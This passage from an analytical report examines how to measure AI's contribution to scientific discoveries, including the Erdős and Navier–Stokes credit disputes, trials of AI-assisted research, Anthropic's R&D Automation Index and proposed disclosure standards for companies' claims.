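| Claude's enzyme system | 19 reports | One, for its RNA only | Whether the enzyme works, what it does and who found it first |
| Claude's binders | Designs for 15 targets | At least one design for 14 targets | Whether any could become a drug |
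| ΦX174 genomes | Nearly 300 | 16 | How novel the 16 are |

The second column adds up to more than 381,000, nearly all from one system's calculations. The third column is a better basis for comparison, but even there a "pass" can mean anything from producing some RNA to being a working virus.

Anyone measuring AI's progress in science has to state which stage of research they are counting and what they count there, such as designs or targets. Otherwise a company could report ten times as many discoveries as the year before just because its model proposed ten times as many candidates, even if laboratories tested no more than before.

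Counting only useful results would avoid that problem, but those results come too late. A medicine that reaches patients in 2026 may have begun as a candidate in 2016, so it would reflect the AI of that time. It would be better to track each year's candidates along the chain and publish the numbers at every stage. For the 2026 candidates, most of the later columns would still be empty, showing readers that those results were pending.

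## How much of a result is the AI's own?

A result is more the AI's own if nobody had found it before (novelty), people supplied little of the work (autonomy), and people wouldn't have found it soon anyway (counterfactual effect). A result often has some of these qualities without the others. A model that finds a forgotten proof without help has worked autonomously but found nothing new, and a model that proves a new theorem alone may do so only a week before a mathematician would have.

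### Had anyone found it before?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and partly worked out eleven more. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, which sounded as though the model had proved ten new theorems. GPT-5 had instead found published papers that already contained the solutions.

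The problems came from Thomas Bloom's website, which labelled them open. Bloom explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and he called the posts "a dramatic misinterpretation". The researchers admitted their mistake, and most of the posts disappeared. The phrase "found solutions" contributed to the confusion because it can describe either a literature search or a proof. According to The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, knew which of these GPT-5 had done and used the phrase anyway.

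Finding the papers was still useful. Mathematicians in different fields often use different terms for the same thing, so a keyword search can easily miss a solution. Anyone planning to work on one of the ten problems could now read the answer instead. Terence Tao thought at the time that saving people this kind of work was the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

The claim was also easy to refute, because the papers were public and the person who kept the list responded right away. Refuting such a claim is much harder when the possible source is private, like the thesis drafts in the dispute over Claude's enzyme system.

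The proof of a new theorem may use many existing ideas. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that OpenAI's sphere-packing result, one of ten it announced in August 2026, relied on a 2016 paper of his. He accused the company of "running roughshod over the work of others", a remark reprinted in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026). OpenAI said it would make updates in line with academic practice.

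In an open letter reported by Mint in September, twenty-five leading mathematicians complained that companies often announce results too hastily to cite earlier work. An announcement without those citations makes the AI's contribution look larger than it was, even if every theorem in it is new.

### How people's work drops out of sight

A company can truthfully say that a model wrote every line of a proof and still leave out a lot of human work. Someone usually chose the problem, and a specialist who picks one that looks solvable has done part of the work. Someone may also have given hints. If a model is told to look for a disproof, for example, it doesn't have to try for a proof as well. Even the news that a rival has solved the problem is a hint, because the team then knows that a large effort is likely to succeed.

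Discarding bad outputs is easier to overlook. Suppose a model's proofs of a certain theorem are correct 5% of the time. A mathematician who collects 40 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87% chance of getting at least one correct proof, but she has to find it among the wrong ones. If she publishes only that attempt, the model appears to have solved the problem on the first try. If Lean checks the proofs, finding the correct one takes no mathematical skill, so she contributes less, but readers still don't learn about the other attempts.

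Rewriting an AI's draft can lead readers to overestimate either the AI or the human author. A mathematician who tidies up the draft may repair a gap, and the finished paper won't show where. A polished paper can also suggest that its human author understands more than he does.

Levent Alpöge was unusually open about how much Claude contributed to his note on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, he steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He added in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits when Claude gets the credit, but few mathematicians would admit this about their own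 proof unless it were true.

### The refutability gap

The complaint that outsiders can't test such claims is older than most of the famous results. Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argued in January that recent claims about AI reasoning fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test for a scientific statement, which is that evidence could in principle show it to be false. He is concerned with claims that a model discovered something by reasoning, and not with whether the thing discovered is true. He gives several reasons:

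- Companies keep much of their training data private and offer no tools for searching it, so outsiders can't tell whether a finding was already there. Even a search might miss a source that used different words or another language.
- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment.
- Researchers generally don't publish the transcript of their exchange with the model. One transcript may not be enough anyway, because many models carry summaries over from earlier chats.
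- Researchers rarely report their failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved with the same resources but no AI.

Mossel wants developers to publish the training method, the training data with a good search tool, the model itself and the full transcript.

A proof in Lean answers some of his objections:

| Objection | What a Lean proof settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
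| Unsearchable training data | The theorem is true | Whether somebody had already written down the proof or its main idea |
| Changing models | Anyone can recheck the proof, even after the model has gone | Whether the model could find it again |
| Missing transcripts | Nothing | Who supplied which idea |
| Missing failures | The proof is valid however many attempts failed | How often the model succeeds |
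| No comparison without AI | Nothing | When people would have got there |

When an AI solves a famous problem, there is less reason to worry that it found the solution in its training data. If a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been on the internet, some specialist would very probably have noticed. This argument is much weaker for obscure problems, as the ten Erdős solutions showed, and it doesn't rule out that individual ideas in a proof came from the training data.

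Mossel overstates his case, though. Bloom refuted the claim about the ten Erdős problems without access to GPT-5's training data. People can sometimes disprove such claims, so the difficulty is practical. In the harder cases, only the company has the evidence. Mossel also asks for more disclosure than many questions require. For example, testing whether a hint mattered requires the prompts and some way to run the model, but not the training data. No frontier lab seems likely to publish everything on his list.

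### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on fluid equations for about a year, as a personal project without official support from their employers. They used language models, including Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, to extend a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for making such equations break down by applying an outside force. On 7 September 2026 they published three results, one of them about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. The next day OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, which also relies on an outside force.

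OpenAI says it set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two of them. For Navier–Stokes, it gave some groups of agents the versions that would show the flow stays smooth and other groups the versions that would show it breaks down, so staff didn't have to guess the answer. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved an Euler problem in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to gather and share the most useful insights from each group. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance.

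Buckmaster had two concerns about where the proof came from. According to Understanding AI, he wrote that "almost nobody" else was working on the forced route and that OpenAI had taken it up only after the rumours began. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but when he asked again about training, he said, "I did not get an answer". He said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data, and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

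OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. In its announcement, the company said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. The following evening, it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

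The second statement is firmer but narrower. The first covered both men's use of OpenAI's products with no time limit, while the second covers only Buckmaster's prompts from two months. Those are probably the months that matter most, since the pair made their main progress in August. But the second statement excludes Alpöge's prompts and any older drafts, and it includes no explanation of how OpenAI knows.

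The evidence on whether rumours gave OpenAI its route is mixed. If OpenAI tried every version of the problem, it didn't need a tip about the right one. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI wrote, in a post reprinted by eChai Ventures, that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", which would have pointed OpenAI away from looking for a breakdown. OpenAI's agents could also read a cached copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. However, Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had its AI pursue a path based partly on rumours of a strategy that might work. He had no obvious reason to invent this, since he was defending the company against the charge that it trained on private sessions, but he doesn't work there. Sam Altman said that the two approaches "appear to be different", but Buckmaster disputes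 this, according to Live Science.

The two sides also disagree about how much people contributed. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck first told Alpöge that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. Bubeck says his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. Both could be right, because on OpenAI's own account, staff steered the agents several times but nobody gave them a mathematical idea. "Very little human input" may therefore describe the proof fairly but be misleading about the project as a whole.

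The angriest part of the dispute was about authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says he "never ever" asked for Alpöge to be removed from his own work, but thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologised for asking why Buckmaster would risk his career by going public. These conversations were private, and TNW had not verified either version. The conversations also reveal little about how the model found the proof. TNW suggests investigating that by finding out which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and what the agents' logs contain.

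### Would people have got there anyway?

Buckmaster and Alpöge might soon have solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem themselves. Tao read their papers before publication and saw no reason in principle why their method couldn't extend that far. Alex Gerko, a trading-firm founder who funds a prize for AI mathematics, argued that the result was a few months away on an ordinary budget. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper claiming a stronger result than OpenAI's, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Nobody outside the team had checked the claim when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported it. If it holds up, OpenAI's 10,000 agents may have brought the forced result forward by only a few months.

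But the pair used AI too, so the comparison shows only what OpenAI's internal model added when Claude and Codex were already available. Without any AI, the wait would probably have been much longer. Buckmaster said that he and a model had done in a month what he had expected to take years. A company that claims to have sped up a discovery should therefore say whether it is comparing with no AI or with the AI that people already had.

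The Riemann hypothesis might soon have been proved without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If the draft is correct, Claude may have beaten Masullo by very little. But Claude's expected effect can be large even if a human proof was probably close. Suppose there is an 80% chance that experts would have accepted Masullo's proof after a year, and a 20% chance that the problem would have stayed open for another 40 years. The expected delay without Claude is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.8 years, even though the most likely delay is one year.

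Yang–Mills is almost the reverse case. Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme had "no obvious showstoppers" but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model needed a lot of skilled labour and perhaps few new ideas. Yet nobody had completed the programme in more than thirty years, so the model may have made a large difference even if its work was only modestly original.

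### Tests that could divide the credit

The simplest test is to run the original prompt many more times on the same model, with the same tools and budget. If the model often succeeds, it didn't need anything from people beyond the prompt. A few failures prove little, because a model with a 30% chance of success would fail three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%).

Rerunning the Navier–Stokes effort would be expensive, since OpenAI put the price of a similar one at $15 million. Testers also couldn't repeat it with a single prompt and model, because staff wrote later prompts using the agents' intermediate results and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. And testers would have to limit the agents to the internet as it was on 1 September, or the agents could look up the answer.

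Testers can measure how much the hints in a prompt helped by removing them and comparing success rates. A successful rerun alone doesn't show this. Suppose OpenAI's agents solved the problem in 12 of 20 runs with the Euler solution and in 3 of 20 without it. The Euler solution would clearly have helped, but the agents had found it themselves, so people would deserve credit only for deciding to pass it on.

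Removing hints one at a time can make useful hints look worthless. If either of two hints is enough, removing just one makes no difference, so testers should also remove both together. The human's choice of problem is harder to remove, though testers could give the agents a long list of problems and let them choose. First Proof's second batch avoided hints altogether by allowing no human help during the run.

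To find out whether a result depended on a key paper, a developer could train a model only on data from before the paper appeared. If that model still took Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's route, it didn't need their work. If it failed, it might just be a weaker model, because leaving out several years of data removes much more than one line of research. Removing only the key papers and everything that discusses them would be fairer, but finding every paraphrase is very hard. Retraining a frontier model is also very expensive, and a small model might fail for lack of ability.

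OpenAI could address Buckmaster's question about Codex more easily, by showing an outside examiner a dated record of the model's training data. The record would have to run into September, because OpenAI says training began on 28 August and was still under way during the effort. If the record is complete and the pair's sessions aren't in it, the model did not learn from them directly. The examiner would also have to check whether any of the data came from other models trained on those sessions.

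Full logs would show what people typed, which files the agents opened and when the decisive idea first appeared. They can't show what the model had learned beforehand, which is why Anthropic's transcripts did not end the argument over its enzyme system. Logs would also omit conversations among staff, such as one about a rumour, unless somebody wrote them down.

Long logs are also hard to read. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the pieces of words that models write in, while working on Navier–Stokes. That is roughly 100 billion words, which would take one person more than 700 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute, so software would have to do most of the searching. The prompts that staff wrote must be far shorter. OpenAI says it offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all of them. If it published them with their dates, everyone could judge whether "very little human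 input" was accurate.

None of these tests can show when people would have found the result without the AI. The best evidence would be forecasts in which specialists, before hearing about the AI's proof, recorded how soon they expected a solution and who was close to one. A rival's claim to have been close is hard to check once the proof is known.

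## Is science as a whole getting faster?

AI speeds up some scientific tasks, but no good evidence yet shows that it has made science as a whole much faster. A recent speedup could easily have gone unnoticed, because most of the careful studies used models from 2024 or 2025. Research projects also involve a lot that AI barely affects, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

### Why speeding up one step isn't enough

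Suppose AI affects a share *p* of the time a project takes, and makes that share *s* times faster. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p, and the affected part now takes p/s. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI makes 40% of a project ten times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6 times faster. Even an AI that did its share instantly would only raise the speed-up to 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

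In biomedicine, *p* may be much smaller. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman imagines a project in which reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making those tasks 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%. The 5% is only an illustration, but his list of what fills the rest of the time is realistic. Grants take 12 to 18 months from submission to award, recruiting patients takes years, breeding the right mice takes many months, and researchers wait for ethics approval and peer review.

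Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. By the formula, that requires *p* to be at least 0.9, even if AI does its share instantly. AI would also have to shorten most of the items on Blekhman's list.

The formula assumes that scientists still do the same steps the same number of times, but AI might also reduce the number of experiments they need. Suppose a project consists of 20 weeks of reading, planning and analysis and five six-week experiments, for a total of 50 weeks. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the project takes 2 + 30 = 32 weeks, which is the same speed-up of 1.6. If better hypotheses also cut the experiments from five to two, it takes 2 + 12 = 14 weeks, a speed-up of about 3.6. AI can also make the project longer, if its ideas are worse than the scientists' own or its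 work needs a lot of checking.

Laboratories can also speed up the slow steps. Blekhman describes a startup, Capable, which announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules designs drugs, and most of the speed came from things like pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman reasonably concludes that the speed-up didn't come from the AI, but the example also suggests that some bottlenecks can be removed once somebody has a reason to pay for it.

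Four kinds of evidence bear on whether any of this is happening, and none of them measures science as a whole:

| Evidence | What it compares | What it has found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Work with AI, and a scientist's guess about the same work without it | Days or months saved on one step | People choose which cases to report |
| Randomised trials | People who get AI by lottery, and people who don't | Mixed, from slower work to large gains on some tasks | The models are old by the time of publication |
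| Publication data | Papers or authors that use AI, and others | More papers and more citations | Scientists choose whether to use AI |
| Company indices | A company's work now, and some months earlier | AI leads far more of the work than before | The company rates itself |

### What scientists say AI saved them

OpenAI's best-known collection of case reports, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, November 2025), describes how the model helped with research in mathematics, physics, biology and other fields. Half of its 14 authors list OpenAI as an affiliation.

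Sébastien Bubeck's own case concerns gradient descent, a method that searches for a function's lowest point by repeatedly stepping downhill. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on which step sizes guarantee that no step lowers the function's value by more than the step before it. That version proved the guarantee for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function's slope can change. A later version, which the model didn't have, raised the limit to 1.75/L, the best possible value. GPT-5 Pro proved the guarantee for step sizes up to 1.5/L in under 18 minutes. Bubeck estimates that some experts could have done this in hours and that most would have needed a few days.

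This was the first paper he tried, so he didn't pick it from a long list of failures. But the attempt didn't speed up any actual project, because people had already found the better result. It is evidence about how fast the model can do one step (*s* in the formula), not about *p*.

In another case, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. He then started a new session with a simpler equation for flat space. After this warm-up, the model solved the black-hole version in 18 minutes. Lupsasca suggests that the right prompts can shorten the time from idea to publishable result from months to days.

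However, he had already found the symmetries himself, so he knew that the first answer was wrong and that it was worth trying again. A physicist who didn't know the answer might have used the same prompts, believed the model, dropped the problem, and lost months.

Bubeck and colleagues are open about such failures, and warn that results can depend on a prompt's exact wording. But nobody counted the sessions that wasted a scientist's time, so the cases can't show the average effect. Later claims are larger but no better supported. According to Blekhman, the claim that FutureHouse's system Kosmos does six months of research in a day is based on estimates from early users. The theorems of 2026 are much more impressive than anything in the GPT-5 report, but they too are selected cases, and they are little evidence of how long the rest of a mathematician's work takes.

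### What randomised trials found

A randomised trial avoids this selection by assigning AI access by lottery. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help beginners acquire skills that might be misused to make a virus, so the trial also tests whether AI speeds up practical laboratory work.

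The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks without human guidance. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus.

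Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. AI was much less useful for cloning DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

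Over the trial, participants without AI came to believe more strongly that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask scientists how much faster AI would make them.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which tested AI feedback on manuscripts. The researchers took 31,020 preprints from the first half of 2024 and emailed AI-written comments on a random half to the papers' authors. Papers in that half had 12.55% more revisions over the next month, an increase from about 40 to 45 per 1,000 papers. The effect was clearest for authors outside English-speaking countries and for those early in their careers, who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments. The other authors received no email, so some of the effect could come from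 being reminded of the paper. A revision also doesn't mean that the science got better or came sooner.

Scientists also write a lot of software, and trials of how AI affects programming have had mixed results. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. In another trial, experienced developers working on code they knew well were about 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025. In a 2026 experiment, 69 students, researchers and developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, they completed more than twice as much of a typical task, but their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. This matters in science because researchers who don't understand their own analysis are less likely to notice when it is wrong.

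AI models kept improving between each of these trials and the publication of its results. Wang and colleagues sent out their comments in the summer of 2024 and reported the results in May 2026. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for software tasks, models' time horizons would have grown roughly eight- to tenfold in between. The trials are therefore poor evidence about what the models of late 2026 would do, though they are still the best evidence that AI's effect on a task can't be guessed from its exam scores.

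### More papers, but more science?

Publication data cover far more scientists than any trial. Stanford HAI counted about 80,000 papers on or using AI in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% from the year before. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared the novelty and citations of about 698,000 papers from 2004 to 2024 that used AI with those of 430,000 that didn't. Depending on the measure, the AI papers were 4.8 to 11.6 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for novelty and citations combined.

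Ding and colleagues measured novelty partly by how unusual a paper's combination of sources was. Papers that applied an existing AI tool were 19.1 points more likely than non-AI papers to rank in the top tenth on this measure. But a paper that uses image recognition to study cells has to cite both computer science and biology, so its combination counts as unusual even if the biology is routine. They acknowledge that this may explain much of the result. They also measured whether a paper introduced a term that others later used, which such citations don't affect, and there the advantage was only 2.3 points.

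The deeper problem is that scientists choose whether to use AI. Ambitious or well-funded groups may adopt it sooner, and they would probably have published more highly cited papers anyway. The study accounts for the number of authors, the field and the year, but it can't account for talent or money. It also can't detect when scientists use a chatbot to write or to think of ideas, as many now do.

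Ding and colleagues also describe a 2026 paper in *Nature* in which Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish more, get more citations and lead projects earlier. Hao and colleagues also found that AI use is associated with a narrower range of topics across science. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kusumegi and colleagues similarly linked the use of language models to more manuscripts, and warned that polished writing had become a less reliable sign of quality. Individual scientists can therefore benefit from AI much more than science as a whole does.

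Comparing papers by the same person removes some of the differences in talent. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) does this for economists. Papers that disclosed AI use credited 0.548 more research assistants than other papers by the same economist, and they were longer, mostly in their appendices. If AI were simply replacing assistants, we would expect fewer of them. Perhaps AI lets economists take on bigger projects, or perhaps they use AI, or disclose using it, mainly on projects that would have been big anyway.

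More papers might even slow science down. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, as far as it can be measured, stayed constant or slowed. For example, scientists in one survey rated the Nobel-winning discoveries of the 1980s about as important as those of the 1910s, despite much more funding and staff. They argue that researchers can read only so much, so when too many papers are published, researchers stick to famous work and miss new ideas. On this view, making papers faster to write doesn't remove the bottleneck in scientific progress.

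Errors make this worse, because other people waste time building on them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that mistakes in machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before generative AI.

They admit that their measures of progress are weak. One, based on citation patterns, doesn't classify the AlphaFold paper as disruptive. The slowdown began decades before language models, so it isn't evidence of how AI affects science. AI might also ease the bottleneck by finding the few papers worth reading. But their argument shows that a rise in the number of papers is very weak evidence of acceleration.

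### The paper that MIT disavowed

In late 2024, a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, seemed to fill the gaps in the other evidence. He reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to its 1,018 scientists in random order, which let him compare scientists with and without the tool in a real laboratory, from ideas to products. He wrote that with the tool they discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product designs, and that the best scientists gained the most.

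Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and journalists and policy writers cited it widely. In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew about materials research asked the two economists how the tool worked, and why he had never heard of a laboratory with such gains. They took the concerns to MIT, which reviewed the paper confidentially. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its findings. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from a preprint server and from the journal considering it. MIT said Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. It didn't publish its evidence, citing student privacy.

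The numbers were large enough to be exciting but still believable, and they arrived when people badly wanted a figure for AI's effect on science. Readers could follow the statistics but couldn't see the data. The paper also didn't name the company, so readers couldn't check the claimed rise in patents against public records. Some real laboratory may have had gains like these, but this paper is not evidence that one did.

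### What Anthropic measures about itself

Companies' figures about their own research also depend on private data. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Epoch AI developed the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

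Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It operated at AL3 or above on more than 90% of the work and at AL5 on none. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic has said its own models did the rating, so the index would be too high if those models overrated AI's part in the projects.

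The index measures autonomy, not speed. Suppose that each share of the work takes the same share of the time. If only the work Claude leads has become faster, the formula limits the overall speed-up to 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35. If everything at AL3 or above has become faster, the limit is about 1 / 0.1 = 10. We can't tell from the index alone where Anthropic is in this range.

Anthropic's safety tests address speed more directly. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is "not close to substituting" for its research staff and doesn't cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This finding is more believable than most company claims about AI research because it makes the product look less powerful. But crossing the threshold would have brought stricter safety duties, so Anthropic had some reason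 to prefer this result.

Anthropic's researchers seem to feel a larger effect. gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 of them in March 2026, and that the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with the model Claude Mythos Preview. This can be consistent with the system card, because a fourfold speed-up on two-thirds of the work doubles the laboratory's overall pace, and the same speed-up on a smaller share less than doubles it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company describes as a case of Amdahl's law.

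The researchers may also be wrong about their own output. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses one of Anthropic's risk reports, notes that surveys like this rarely get well-calibrated answers. In METR's own trial, developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. But the review also says that AI research could speed up substantially well before AI can do all of it.

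Even a perfect index of this kind would cover only AI research, where most of the work happens on computers. It would provide little evidence about the pace of fields like biology, where a researcher may wait months for her mice.

### Is the effect small or just late?

The evidence so far fits two readings. The first is that AI's effect on science is small and will stay small for a long time, because the slow steps are physical and institutional. The trials found modest gains, mostly on single steps, and the growth in papers may not mean any growth in knowledge.

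The other reading is that the effect is large but delayed. Models that can do original mathematics have existed for only months, while Ding and colleagues compared papers only up to 2024, and laboratory projects take years. Blekhman expects little acceleration soon, but he describes a precedent for a delayed effect. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains did appear in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around computers, so the productivity data available in 1990 were a poor guide to the following decade.

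The two readings may be true of different fields. In mathematics, AI has produced results that people had failed to find for decades, so it is hard to believe that the effect there is small, although understanding may be growing more slowly than the number of theorems. In laboratory biology, neither reading predicts much that we could have seen by now. The idea of a lag is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the effect needs more time, so they should state in advance what they expect to see and when.

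Some observations would separate the readings:

| What to observe | If the effect is small | If it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Time from idea to replicated result, in laboratories that have used strong models for years | Hardly changes | Falls, first where laboratories have reorganised |
| Fields with quick experiments, compared with slow ones | Little change in either | Quick fields speed up first |
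| Success of the hypotheses that AI ranks highest | About the same as lower-ranked ones | Clearly higher, so scientists need fewer experiments |
| How researchers spend their time | More of it goes on waiting and checking | The time saved goes into new projects |

A reader of Blekhman's essay suggested a cheap way to collect the third kind of evidence. Whenever a laboratory tests an AI's top candidates, it could also test two or three that the AI ranked lower, and compare how often each group succeeds. Universities could collect the fourth kind by recording how researchers use their time, which is one of the metrics that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes for AI companies.

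A small acceleration is also harder to notice than a large one. Suppose a field normally produces about 100 replicated findings a year and AI raises this to 120. If we compare one year before the change with one year after it, the expected difference is 20, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 15. With three years on each side, the expected difference is 60 and the typical chance difference is about 26, so researchers could begin to be confident of an acceleration only at that point. A doubling to 200 would be obvious within a year of the new findings being replicated.

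## What should a company disclose with a scientific claim?

A company that announces a scientific result from an AI model should say which model produced it, what prompts people gave the model, how many problems and runs the company tried, and how much computing it used. The company should also say what people contributed, which sources the model drew on, who checked the result, and which faults it knows about. Mathematicians asked for most of this in 2026, and OpenAI supplied part of it with its October release.

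### What mathematicians have asked for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) came first, on 2 June. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University the previous September. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Most of its advice on disclosure is for individual mathematicians. They should list the tools and computing they used for each paper, take full responsibility for its correctness, and try to find and credit the sources behind an AI's ideas. If they can't find those sources, they should say so.

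The declaration asks collaborations between mathematicians and companies to meet at least the same standards. But mathematicians have never had to list the problems they failed to solve, so a company could follow the declaration and still publish only its successes. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes the drafters' concern that companies may focus on questions that show off their models but matter little to mathematics.

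In September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They warned that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by 22 September. The letter was mainly a protest, but it led to a list of requirements.

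In response to the letter, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they decided to create an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invite others to join. It is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that OpenAI formed the panel, which overstates the company's role.

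AGMAI's nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Srivastava helped organise First Proof, and Tillmann is a vice president of the International Mathematical Union. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that members accept no payment for the work and have no decision-making power at any company. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they have signed nothing limiting what they say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". He admits that companies can ignore the advice and will probably try to use it for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad practice if they refused to advise companies that asked how to do better.

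### Stop, or else publish quickly

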